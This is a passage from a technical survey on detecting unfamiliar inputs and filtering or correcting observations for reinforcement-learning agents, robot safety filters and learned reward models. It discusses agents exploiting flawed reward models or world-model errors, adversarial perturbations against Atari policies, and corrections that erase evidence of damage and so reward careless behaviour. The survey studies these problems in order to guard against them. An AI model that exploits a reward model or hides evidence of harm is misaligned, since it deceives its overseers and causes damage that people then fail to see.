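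Haider and colleagues focus on the environment's dynamics rather than the agent's uncertainty, and define an OOD situation as a severe change in those dynamics. They do not expect a detector to raise an alarm after a minor change, because the policy should perform as well as before. This resembles the "accurate set" definition, in which an input counts as familiar if the model handles it correctly.

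*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sensory anomalies, which change only what the agent observes, from semantic anomalies, which change the environment's dynamics. Sensory anomalies are the more direct threat to a reward model that scores camera images. A smudge on the lens could change its scores, but stronger gravity might not, because a cup on the floor looks the same however fast it fell.

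A smudge also causes the same error repeatedly, while most earlier tests used noise that was independent from one step to the next. Nasvytis and colleagues therefore started each episode with independent noise and later switched to noise of the same strength that was correlated over time. PEDM's average AUROC on correlated sensor noise was only 0.59, because single steps still looked plausible.

Their own detector, DEXTER, averaged 0.83 on the same tests. It calculates many statistics for each reading over the last ten steps, then passes them to an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats points as unusual if few splits are needed to separate them from the rest. PEDM was much better at detecting severe changes to CartPole's dynamics, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 against 0.55 to 0.71 for DEXTER. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors. They compared scores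 within the same episode, so drift may have affected these results, although the 2026 follow-up found that drift had no significant effect on DEXTER.

A variant called DEXTER+C adds up the scores over time, much as CUSUM does. Its threshold is set so that about 1% of clean episodes would trigger an alarm. A false-alarm limit per episode is more useful to an operator than one per step, but it can make detection slower. In the follow-up, DEXTER+C took 132 steps on average to raise an alarm, compared with 46 for DEXTER.

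### What a detection guarantee covers

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector and claims that it guarantees a chosen detection rate. Five conditional variational autoencoders learn to reconstruct the next state given the current one. The detector raises an alarm if all five reconstruction errors exceed a threshold set from errors measured in the training environment. For a 95% detection rate, the threshold is the 5th percentile of those errors.

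The guarantee needs an assumption about unfamiliar transitions, because the calibration data contain none. If the networks' errors on unfamiliar transitions are at least as large as on familiar ones, each network's error will exceed the threshold on at least 95% of unfamiliar transitions. But it will also exceed the threshold on 95% of familiar transitions, causing false alarms. Requiring all five networks to agree reduces the false-alarm rate to about 77% if their errors are independent, but in the worst case it reduces the detection rate by the same amount. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate. This fits the earlier proof that every test of single inputs has a blind spot.

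The detector still performed well when the researchers changed LunarLander's gravity, wind or turbulence, or disturbed the agent's actions. Its average AUROC was 0.762, compared with 0.657 for DEXTER and 0.648 for PEDM. PEDM had a much higher score of 0.874 in OOD-RL-Bench, so these results depend heavily on the choice of faults, policy and evaluation method.

### Six environments instead of one

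OOD-RL-Bench's published results come from one simulator and one policy. In their follow-up, Mittag and colleagues tested fifteen detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. PEDM again did well, with an average AUROC of 0.917. Kernel density averaged 0.715 and fell behind Mahalanobis distance, which averaged 0.827. Which of these two did better depended on the number of readings in each observation. Kernel density was better in LunarLander, which has eight readings, but in a humanoid simulation with 45 readings it scored 0.666 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.959.

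A new detector, ACTI, had the highest AUROC, 0.958. It compares how well one network predicts the next state with how well another reconstructs the previous state from the next one. A version with only the forward-predicting network had a similar AUROC and raised alarms slightly sooner, so the researchers recommend it. Averaging scores over 20 steps helped more than comparing the two networks, raising the AUROC by 0.040 in a test at medium severity. Comparing each score with its normal value at that point in the episode added another 0.009, but this requires episodes that follow a similar course, which a robot in continuous use may not have.

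Averaging may also help with faults that come and go. In a simplified version of the game Breakout, ACTI had an AUROC of 0.894 on action-conditioned dynamics, and PEDM had 0.600. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-part pendulum upwards, no detector scored above 0.65 on this fault. The main comparison leaves out action-conditioned dynamics and observation delay because the researchers could not control their severity reliably in every environment. Its averages cover only sensor noise, dropout, regime switches and stuck actuators, so detection looks easier than it would across the full set of faults.

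Speed is less of an obstacle here than with diffusion models. At the measured rates, scoring 50 million steps would take ACTI about a minute and a half and PEDM about three hours. DUO, which processes whole images, would take months.

### Reward exploitation without a fault

None of these studies tested a detector as a guard on a learned reward model. In one check, Mittag and colleagues changed only the recorded rewards. The transition detectors' scores did not change, because these detectors do not use rewards as input. A version of CUSUM that did use rewards detected the change, with AUROC rising from 0.51 to 0.96 as the change grew. A guard on a reward model could monitor predicted rewards in the same way, but they should also rise as an agent learns successfully.

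An agent can exploit a reward model without any fault in its sensors or environment, by reaching states that no annotator labelled under the same physics as before. PEDM's error will stay low in those states if its networks still predict well there, even if the reward model is badly wrong. Prashant and colleagues treat rarely visited states as a separate kind of OOD situation for this reason, and consider PEDM and DEXTER unsuitable for detecting them.

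The follow-up includes a detector aimed at this gap, which measures the Mahalanobis distance of each combination of state and action from the clean data. It can therefore flag unfamiliar behaviour even when the next state is easy to predict. On its own it had an average AUROC of 0.862, and combining it with ACTI brought no improvement. But the tests covered only faults, and every policy was frozen. This detector might be more useful than PEDM when an agent is still learning to maximise a flawed reward, provided that the detector's reference data comes from the states on which people trained the reward model.

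## Robots that avoid states their world model cannot predict

A robot can detect that a situation is unfamiliar too late for the detection to help, such as when a tower of blocks has already begun to fall. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, which steers a robot away from situations that its world model cannot predict before the robot reaches them.

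UNISafe protects a world model and a failure classifier that scores the world model's predictions. The classifier acts like a reward model because it learns from labels which situations are bad, and a policy then optimises its output. It is simpler than most reward models because the labels mark only visible failures, such as a fallen block.

### Scoring imagined futures

The world model's encoder compresses camera images into a latent state z, and its dynamics network predicts the next one. The failure classifier gives each latent state a margin ℓ(z), which is positive if the state looks safe and negative if it looks like a failure. The system then uses a method from control theory, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, to compute a safety value:

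V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)},

where z′ is the predicted state after action a. V is the margin at the worst moment of the future, assuming that the robot acts as safely as it can from now on. If V is negative, the robot can no longer avoid a failure.

Reinforcement learning approximates V and a fallback policy that maximises it, using only trajectories that the world model generates. While the robot runs, a person or another program proposes actions. The robot carries out an action if the predicted next state has a high enough V, and otherwise switches to the fallback policy.

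This works only if the world model's predictions are right. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), which adopts UNISafe's remedy, describes how the safety policy can exploit the world model. The model can make false predictions for unfamiliar combinations of state and action, and the policy learns to favour combinations that the model wrongly predicts to be safe. This resembles reward over-optimisation, but the error can be entirely in the world model.

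### The car that jumps to safety

Seo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated car that must avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle. The world model's training data never show the car entering the rectangle. When the world model predicted such a drive, the imagined car entered the rectangle and then jumped to a safe place elsewhere. The failure classifier can contribute to a crash by correctly scoring that final position as safe.

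A detector that checks only predicted states misses this error, because the car's new position is ordinary. The unfamiliar part is the transition, the combination of state and action that produced the prediction. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) notes that a world model's encoder, dynamics network and image decoder can each fail in this way, and that later stages amplify an early error.

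To test detectors on an unseen hazard, Seo and colleagues recorded 1,000 safe drives that never entered a forbidden region. Because they knew the car's true dynamics, they could calculate which states were unsafe. The density models in the table are normalising flows.

| What the detector scores | Unsafe states judged safe | Safe states judged safe | Test drives that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
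| Density of the latent state | 44% | 99% | 64% |
| Density of the latent state and action | 12% | 98% | 77% |
| Variance of an ensemble's predictions | 3% | 89% | 94% |
| UNISafe's ensemble score | 5% | 93% | 97% |

Adding the action to the density model's input prevented most of the missed hazards.

### How UNISafe flags a transition

UNISafe adds four steps to the basic safety filter.

1. Train an ensemble of five or ten small networks that each output a bell curve over the next state, as in PEDM, but here for latent states.
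2. Score each transition by how much the bell curves differ. The score u is the entropy of their average minus the average of their entropies, a quantity called the Jensen-Rényi divergence.
3. Use held-out trajectories to set a threshold ε, above which a transition counts as OOD.
4. Treat OOD transitions as failures by replacing the margin ℓ(z) with min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}, where κ is a positive constant.

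The divergence in step 2 separates a lack of knowledge from ordinary noise. Suppose two networks predict a block's position with means 2 cm apart. If each bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the score is 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks. If each has a standard deviation of 4 cm, the score is only 0.03, because both networks predict nearly the same noisy outcome. The variance of the two means is the same in both cases, so a detector based on that variance could not distinguish them.

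After step 4, V is also negative wherever the robot can no longer avoid an OOD transition. The filter can therefore intervene several steps before the prediction becomes unreliable. In an extended version, the robot halts and waits for a person if even the fallback action has a score above ε.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

UNISafe sets its threshold by conformal prediction, which ranks scores from held-out data to obtain a guaranteed error rate. The method assumes that the new and held-out data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The steps of a single trajectory are not exchangeable, because each depends on the ones before it, so Seo and colleagues rank whole trajectories instead.

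In one task, they held out 100 trajectories and found the 95th percentile of each trajectory's transition scores. They used the 96th smallest of these 100 values as the threshold. For a new trajectory from the same source, there is at least a 95% probability that at least 95% of its transitions score no higher than the threshold. In the worst case, the detector flags an average of 9.75% of familiar transitions.

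The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar trajectories. Because the threshold is set on familiar data alone, the guarantee does not determine how many unfamiliar transitions the detector catches. It also does not show that the world model predicts correctly whenever the score is low, or that the robot will avoid failures. The limit on false alarms may itself stop holding once the filter starts overriding actions, since the robot's trajectories may then differ from the held-out ones.

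The results depend heavily on the threshold. When Seo and colleagues raised it by 0.3 in the car test, the share of unsafe states judged safe rose from 5% to 56%. Lowering it by 0.3 reduced the share of safe states judged safe from 93% to 85%.

### Pulling blocks from a tower

In a simulated task, a Franka robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The researchers trained the world model on 3,000 trajectories and tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions. LatentSafe is an earlier filter without an uncertainty score. The "successes only" filter was trained only on successful trajectories and treated every failure as merely unfamiliar.

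| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe with a density model | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| UNISafe with ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate without reducing the number of successes, though it overrode more than a third of the actions. The version with ensemble variance had slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of attempts unfinished. The "successes only" result suggests that detecting unfamiliarity does not replace labelled failures.

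Seo and colleagues also compared the filter with a soft penalty. They trained a policy to maximise predicted reward minus 0.5u, and it failed in 63% of attempts. Adding UNISafe reduced this to 26%, but left a third of the attempts unfinished. When the blocks varied in size, weight and friction, adding UNISafe reduced the failure rate from 95% to 36%. They reported only one penalty weight, so a better-tuned penalty might have failed less often.

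The benefit depends on how well the training data cover the hazards. In another car task, the researchers added random drives, some of which hit the obstacle, to 1,000 expert drives. They measured each filter's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe states. With 50 random drives, UNISafe scored 0.93 and LatentSafe 0.84. With 500, both scored 0.97.

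The last test used a real Franka arm and a Jenga tower. The training data contained 720 trajectories, including 90 failures. The researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower, this time with a filter that could intervene. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with LatentSafe. Every replayed sequence was a failure, so this result does not measure how often UNISafe would interrupt good play. The researchers also showed a person playing with the filter active, but reported no false-alarm rate.

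### Earlier and simpler penalties

The idea of treating unfamiliar transitions as failures comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides combinations of state and action into known and unknown. A combination is known if the learned dynamics are guaranteed to be accurate there, within a set tolerance. In the agent's simulated training environment, every unknown combination leads to HALT, a state the agent can never leave, where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted penalty is 100κ.

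Kidambi and colleagues proved that, if κ is as large as the largest possible reward, a policy's value in this pessimistic environment is at most slightly higher than its value in the real one. A policy that does well in the pessimistic environment should therefore do about as well in reality. However, the proof assumes a known reward function, so it does not cover errors in a reward model.

MOReL matched or beat the best earlier results in many benchmark tests, but it may have done so without the HALT state. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that HALT does not appear in the released code. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a later method that ends the episode at an unknown combination and gives zero reward from then on. This deters an agent only if it expects positive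 reward from continuing.

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, use a generative model directly. Their system, WM-VAE, extends a world model called DINO-WM, which represents images with a frozen, pretrained encoder. A variational autoencoder learns to reconstruct the latent states of the training images. The planner samples sequences of actions, predicts the states that follow, and minimises

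distance from the goal + w × total reconstruction error of the predicted states.

The goal is an image, so there is no reward model. The researchers tested WM-VAE on three simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to arrange small particles, a rope or a cloth. They measured the distance between the final arrangement and the goal. The table shows how each weight w changed this distance compared with DINO-WM alone (w = 0). Negative values are improvements.

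| Weight w | Particles | Rope | Cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | +8% | −27% | −20% |
| 0.25 | −7% | −18% | −42% |
| 0.375 | −6% | −16% | −11% |
| 0.5 | −1% | −7% | −34% |

The best weight helped in every task, but each result is an average over only five scenes, and Jing and Boularias selected the best weight for each task after seeing the results. The cloth results are irregular, which suggests a lot of noise.

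WM-VAE scores predicted states, not transitions, so it has the weakness shown in the car example. If the world model moved an object to a familiar but wrong position, the autoencoder would probably reconstruct the result well. WM-VAE may still help when a poorly trained world model produces visibly degraded predictions, which might happen with these small training sets. Jing and Boularias acknowledge that the method also discourages the planner from using any unseen state, even a good one.

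### Remaining in familiar regions later

A filter that checks only the next step can allow an action that makes a later failure unavoidable. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) compares this to a drone that flies straight towards a tree because there is no obstacle immediately ahead. By the time the tree is one step away, the drone can't turn fast enough to avoid it. Similarly, an action can be common in the training data but lead to a state where every available action is rare in that data.

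Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, address this by scoring an action by the lowest density the agent will have to pass through if it makes the best possible choices afterwards. Let P(s, a) be the density of a state and action in the training data. Their score G starts at −log P(s, a), and training repeatedly applies the update

G(s, a) ← max{−log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′)},

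where s′ is the next state. Apart from the reversed sign, this has the same form as UNISafe's safety value. UNISafe tracks the worst safety margin, and a Lyapunov density model tracks the worst density.

Suppose turning left has a density of 0.3 but forces the agent through a later step with a density of 0.01. Turning right has a density of 0.2, and the agent can stay at 0.2 or above from then on. An ordinary density filter with a threshold of 0.1 accepts both actions. A Lyapunov density model assigns 0.01 to turning left and 0.2 to turning right, so the same threshold rules out the left turn.

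Planning further ahead with an ordinary density filter does not solve the problem. Kang and colleagues proved that for any planning horizon, there is a case in which the agent reaches a region of almost zero density just after the horizon ends, even if the planner knows the true dynamics and density.

The experiments covered a simulated one-legged hopping robot, a lunar lander and the control of a patient's blood glucose. The method improved on an ordinary density filter in several cases. The hopper showed the familiar problem of choosing a threshold, since it fell over when the threshold was loose and stood still when it was strict. Standing still kept it in a dense region but did not accomplish the task.

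The score G is learned, so it can be wrong on unfamiliar inputs, and the guarantee weakens as G's errors grow. The experiments protected a learned dynamics model, not a reward model. The same method could in principle keep an agent near a reward model's labelled data, if the data include enough consecutive steps to show where each action leads.

### Confident predictions that are wrong

UNISafe relies on its ensemble's predictions differing when the world model is wrong. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that this can fail over long predictions in the type of world model that UNISafe uses. On four simulated control tasks, the researchers had the model predict 50 steps from unfamiliar states, then ran the same actions in the simulator for comparison.

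The ensemble's disagreement was high at first but soon fell to its normal level, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The predictions seemed to drift back towards well-known regions of the latent space, much as the imagined car jumped to a familiar place. UNISafe might still catch such a case because its safety value depends on the worst moment, which includes the early spike in disagreement. But errors also built up without an early spike when the predictions started from familiar states.

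Berger and colleagues also found that reward predictions were accurate when new observations kept correcting the latent state, but systematically too high when the world model ran without them. A reward model can therefore be accurate on real observations and still overrate imagined behaviour. Checking whether each imagined state looks familiar would not reveal this error, because imagined states drift towards familiar ones.

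In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested UNISafe on a car that entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's score stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. The score was no higher inside the zone than outside, because the networks had all learned the same normal dynamics.

Cao and Bansal's alternative, like PEDM, checks each prediction against what happens next. Its error is the distance between the predicted latent state and the one that the encoder infers from the next observation. The method then draws a sphere around the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value inside it. It adjusts the sphere's radius so that the error exceeds the radius about 20% of the time. The target miss rate falls by 0.04 after an error larger than the radius, which tends to enlarge the sphere, and rises by 0.01 after a smaller one. In the slippery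 zone, the error jumped and the filter steered the car away in time.

They then tested UNISafe and three competing filters in 480 runs on a real robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, UNISafe's score again stayed low in the example they show, and the best competing filter rescued 50% fewer failing runs than UNISafe. UNISafe did well when the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, which it flagged as an unfamiliar action.

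Prediction error is available only after the robot has acted, so it can't help while a policy trains entirely on imagined trajectories. An ensemble can help then because it can score untried actions.

### Filters that refuse too much

Cao and Bansal also found the opposite problem in a simulated task where an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they delayed the images or changed the world model's time step, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled. The arm kept entering states that UNISafe classed as OOD, and the fallback policy could not get it out of them.

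A filter with a conformal guarantee can still be too cautious. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies filters whose threshold is calibrated on hazards instead of familiar data. This calibration limits the share of unsafe actions that a filter accepts, but not the share of safe actions that it refuses. If the encoder gives a safe and an unsafe situation almost the same latent state, the filter has to refuse both in order to refuse the unsafe one.

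Mootz and colleagues measure the overlap between safe transitions and hazards by dividing latent states and actions into small cells and calculating the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe transitions to reject every hazard in the data.

They tested three designs in a maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a block that was visible only in the camera images. In the first design, the classifier used the world model's own latent states. In the second, it used those of a world model trained jointly on safety labels, and in the third, those of a separate encoder trained only on the labels. All the filters had the same 2% limit on accepted hazards.

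| Latent states from | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained jointly on labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of the goals, but many other runs ended in a collision. The world model's encoder had discarded almost all information about the block. The world model's filter met the 2% limit on average because most hazards involved walls, but it accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused.

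This complicates the case for using a separate generative model as a guard. Such a guard is useful because a reward model may ignore the features that make an observation unfamiliar, but a world model may also miss features, including those that make the observation dangerous. A reward model that takes a world model's latent states as input has the same limitation. If the encoder has discarded the block, training the reward model on more labels cannot make the robot avoid it unless that training also changes the encoder, and joint training barely changed the encoder in this experiment.

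## Replacing a suspect observation with a predicted or denoised one

A filter that rejects an observation leaves the agent with nothing to act on, even though a robot in mid-movement still has to act. Correction instead gives the policy or reward model a substitute observation. A world model can predict what the agent should be seeing, or a denoiser can move the observation towards typical data. The experiments below protect policies or image classifiers, and none corrects the input of a learned reward model, where correction carries a risk that the other uses mostly lack.

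### Predicting the current frame in Atari

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) used prediction to protect game-playing agents from adversarial perturbations. An attacker computes these changes to an image to make a neural network give a wrong output, and they are too small for a person to notice. For each of five Atari games, the researchers trained a network on a million frames to predict the current frame from earlier frames and actions. The defence then repeats four steps.

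1. Predict the current frame.
2. Run the policy on both the real and the predicted frame, to get two sets of action probabilities.
3. Add up the absolute differences between the two sets.
4. If the total exceeds a threshold, choose the action using the predicted frame.

Suppose the policy gives "up" a probability of 0.9 on the predicted frame and 0.1 on the real one, and "down" the reverse. The absolute differences add up to 1.6, close to the maximum of 2, so the agent would probably ignore the real frame. Unlike a density filter, which measures how strange a frame looks, this test measures whether the difference between the two frames would change the agent's behaviour.

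The agents kept scoring well even when attacks hit a large share of the frames, while agents that responded to each alarm with a random action did not. The earlier frames could also contain perturbations, but the attacker had designed these to fool the policy, so they had little effect on the frame predictor. Lin and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know about the defence, and they left the case of an informed attacker open. In their Pong tests, detection depended heavily on the frame predictor's accuracy.

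A similar guard for a reward model could compare the model's predicted rewards for the two frames. This might catch a sensor fault, but like PEDM, it would miss a loophole that the agent reaches through ordinary play, because both frames would get the same inflated reward.

### A robot that acts on imagined observations

*Dreaming the Unseen* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to robot arms, with a method called Dream Diffusion Policy (DDP). The policy is a diffusion model that generates actions by removing noise from random ones. It shares an encoder with a world model, which predicts the next eight latent states from the last two latent states and eight planned actions. While the robot works, DDP measures D, the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the real one, much as Cao and Bansal's filter does. If an object moves unexpectedly and D exceeds a threshold,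 DDP does the following:

1. A separate program, a pose estimator, finds how far the object has moved from its expected position.
2. The robot shifts its hand by the same distance.
3. The policy carries out the current subtask using only imagined latent states. The world model predicts each new state from the last imagined one.
4. The robot shifts its hand back and computes D again. If D is low, the policy returns to real observations.

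The imagined states are wrong about where the object is, but they still produce useful actions because the shift in step 2 restores the expected position of the hand relative to the object. The pose estimator therefore retains the object's actual position, which the imagined observation leaves out.

The table shows success rates on ten simulated tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark and three tasks on a real Franka arm. For the first two columns of results, the researchers moved objects outside the training area mid-task. "Tracking only" is an earlier policy, DP3, with the same hand shifts but no imagination. For the last column, they did not move the objects, but DDP received no real observations after the start.

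| Task | Tracking only, objects moved | DDP, objects moved | DDP, imagination only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld average | 23.9% | 73.8% | 61.4% |
| Press a button | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Pour tea | 0% | 90% | 80% |
| Stack blocks | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Real-robot average | 3.3% | 83.3% | 76.7% |

Training the policy together with a world model was not enough by itself to handle moved objects. Without tracking or imagination, DDP succeeded in only 1.3% of the MetaWorld runs in which objects had been moved.

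Hu and colleagues' 73.8% success rate in simulation assumes perfect detection and tracking. In MetaWorld, they bypassed the detector, fixed the timing of both the anomaly and the recovery in advance, and had their program move the robot's hand by exactly the right distance. The real-robot tests did use the detector, but with only ten trials per task and a separate threshold for each task. The highest threshold was six times the lowest.

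In another demonstration, a person blocked the camera with a hand, and the robot used imagined observations to finish stacking blocks and pouring tea. The hand affected only what the robot could see, so the imagined scene could still be correct. DDP struggles when an object slips from the gripper, presumably because the imagined sequence continues as if the robot were still holding it.

### Denoising towards typical images

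The second kind of correction needs no history. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo et al., 2022) introduced DiffPure, which cleans an image before a classifier labels it. Like the reconstruction detectors, DiffPure adds random noise to the image and uses a diffusion model to remove it, but it keeps the restored image instead of measuring the error. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and perturbed images closer together, so enough noise masks a perturbation. But too much noise destroys the image's content, and the diffusion model then produces a realistic picture of something else. The best amount was small but differed between types of attack.

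With DiffPure, the classifier correctly labelled 70.64% of attacked CIFAR-10 images and 89.02% of ordinary ones. The best earlier defence that used a similar classifier and no extra data reached 65.24% on attacked images. DiffPure is too slow for real-time use and cannot repair corrupted colours.

Later tests that took the defence fully into account found much less robustness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) reports that accuracy on attacked images fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet when the defence was re-evaluated. A small amount of real protection remains. This matters for reward models because an agent that trains on purified observations learns whatever still earns a high score after purification.

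Liu and Wei also found that purification does not recover the original image. On CIFAR-10, the purified images were about three times as far from the originals as the attacked images were. They attribute the protection to compression. When the added noise is held fixed, purification shrinks the differences between neighbouring images to about a quarter of their size. It mostly removes differences that lead away from typical images, while largely preserving differences among typical ones.

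*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) uses diffusion to purify the observations of reinforcement-learning agents, including Atari players. It reports that purification narrows the gap between true and perturbed observations. This is compatible with Liu and Wei's results because the paper compares the two observations after purifying both, and they can move closer to each other while both move away from the original true observation.

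### Denoising an agent's readings

An agent's history can make denoising more accurate. *DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) combines denoising with prediction by using a diffusion model to estimate the true state from the noisy current observation, the last action and the model's own earlier estimates. Because each estimate depends on previous ones, errors can build up. To reduce this, Yang and Xu train the model on sequences in which it uses its own estimates as input, as it will when the agent is running. They also average 50 denoised samples at each step.

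DMBP was tested on simulated robots with policies trained on recorded data. The table shows one policy's benchmark scores on a one-legged hopping robot, with random errors of standard deviation 0.10 added to every reading.

| Training data | No noise | Noise | Noise and DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice of a partly trained policy | 95.7 | 25.9 | 85.9 |
| Expert behaviour | 104.9 | 24.0 | 56.1 |

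DMBP can also fill in readings from sensors that have stopped working. With the practice data, policies lost little performance when up to five readings were missing. DMBP protects a policy, and it assumes that errors affect only the observation, not the robot's true state.

### How correction can erase evidence of harm

That assumption is critical for a reward model. Suppose an observation has two numbers, x for useful work and y for damage, and the correct reward is x − 2y. All the reference data lie on the line y = 0 because nobody recorded any damage. The agent then does three units of work and two units of damage, so the observation is (3, 2) and the reward should be 3 − 4 = −1.

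A corrector that moves the observation to the nearest reference point changes it to (3, 0), which receives a reward of 3. Even a perfect reward model can give the wrong score here, because the correction has erased the evidence of harm. Rejecting the observation would have preserved the original, which a person could then examine.

Optimisation makes this worse. Suppose the agent can work carefully and reach (1, 0), or carelessly and reach (3, 2).

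| Treatment | Careful work | Careless work | The agent learns to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reward | 1 | −1 | Careful |
| Reject unfamiliar observations and give 0 | 1 | 0 | Careful |
| Correct unfamiliar observations | 1 | 3 | Careless |

Now suppose the agent did no damage and a faulty sensor produced the reading of 2. The true state is (3, 0), so correction gives the right reward, while scoring the raw observation gives −1 and rejection gives 0. The observation is (3, 2) in both cases, so no rule based on this observation alone can give the right reward in both.

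Correction introduces an error equal to the reward of the corrected observation minus the reward of the true state. In this example the error is 3 − (3 − 2y) = 2y, where y is the true damage. Correction is therefore safe when the true damage is zero and the whole deviation is sensor noise. It would also be safe if the reward did not depend on y, for example if y were the colour of a wall.

### Why a better denoiser may not help

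A good denoiser does not simply move every observation to the nearest reference point. It weighs how common real damage is against how large sensor errors usually are. Suppose true damage is always 0 or 2, and the sensor adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. If a share q of cases involve damage, a reading of 2 implies that the odds of real damage are

q/(1 − q) × exp(2/σ²).

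The table shows the average true reward, given x = 3 and a damage reading of 2.

| Share of cases with damage (q) | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1% | 2.72 | −0.87 |
| 50% | −0.52 | −1.00 |

If the reference data contain no damage, even an ideal denoiser treats every damage reading as sensor error, however precise the sensor is. In the second row, damage occurs in 1% of the reference data, but the agent has since learned to cause it half the time. With σ = 1, the denoiser still implies a reward of 2.72, while the correct average is now −0.52. The denoiser's estimate was correct for the reference data, but optimisation has changed how often damage happens.

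With the more precise sensor, the two values are close (−0.87 and −1.00). Good sensors and a few recorded examples of damage can therefore make denoising much safer. The examples must cover the kind of damage the agent causes, which developers may not foresee.

### Telling sensor error from real change

Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments*, study a sensor error that lasts for a whole episode. The observation is o = s + b, where s is the true state and b is an unknown constant offset. Infinitely many pairs of s and b produce the same observation, so one reading cannot separate them. Changes between readings are more informative because the offset cancels:

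o_t − o_{t−1} = s_t − s_{t−1}.

Suppose a robot in a maze moves north three steps and then hits a wall. Even if its position readings are shifted by an unknown offset, it must have started three steps south of a wall. FORL uses a diffusion model to propose positions that fit the recent movements. A second model forecasts possible offsets from those in earlier episodes, and correcting the reading for each one gives a set of forecast positions. For each coordinate, FORL selects the forecast value closest to one of the diffusion model's proposals.

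In a large maze, FORL averaged 38.8, compared with 3.5 for the same policy without correction. A version of DMBP that used the same forecasts scored 12.1, so a method that handles random noise well may handle a persistent offset poorly. FORL's correction works only if the robot still moves as it did in training and the walls have not moved. Otherwise, FORL could treat a real change as a sensor error. A world model that predicts familiar outcomes in unfamiliar situations, like the one whose imagined car jumped to safety, could do the same.

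*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) describes an agent that has several sensors and uses a world model to measure how unexpected each sensor's data are. The agent rejects the sensors that seem too noisy and relies on the others, so it does not have to generate a replacement reading. However, a sensor's data may be surprising because it alone has detected something real. For example, if only the camera can detect that a vase is broken, the agent should not reject the camera's data in favor of data from the other sensors.

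When the world has changed, the world model should change too. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) describes a system that compares predictions with later observations and rewards, much as DDP compares latent states, but responds to a large error by retraining the world model and policy on new data. In one test, socks on the rear wheels of a model car reduced its grip. Its reward fell by about 20% as it slipped in corners, and after retraining it drove slightly slower. If the system had replaced the car's observations with predictions based on normal grip, the car would probably have kept taking corners too fast.

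When the car lost grip, the error in its predicted turning speed rose sharply, but the average error across the predicted observations barely rose, so the fall in reward was an important signal. The reward was a formula based on speed and collisions, which remained valid when the wheels were slippery. A learned reward model might not be reliable after such a change, and retraining the policy on its scores could reinforce the wrong behaviour.

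A system could reduce the risk by letting the policy use the corrected observation to keep a robot steady, while storing the original and withholding the reward until a person or an independent sensor has established what made the original suspect. The robot could then continue through a camera fault without earning reward for damage that the corrected image does not show.

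## Restricting a language model to text its reward model was trained on

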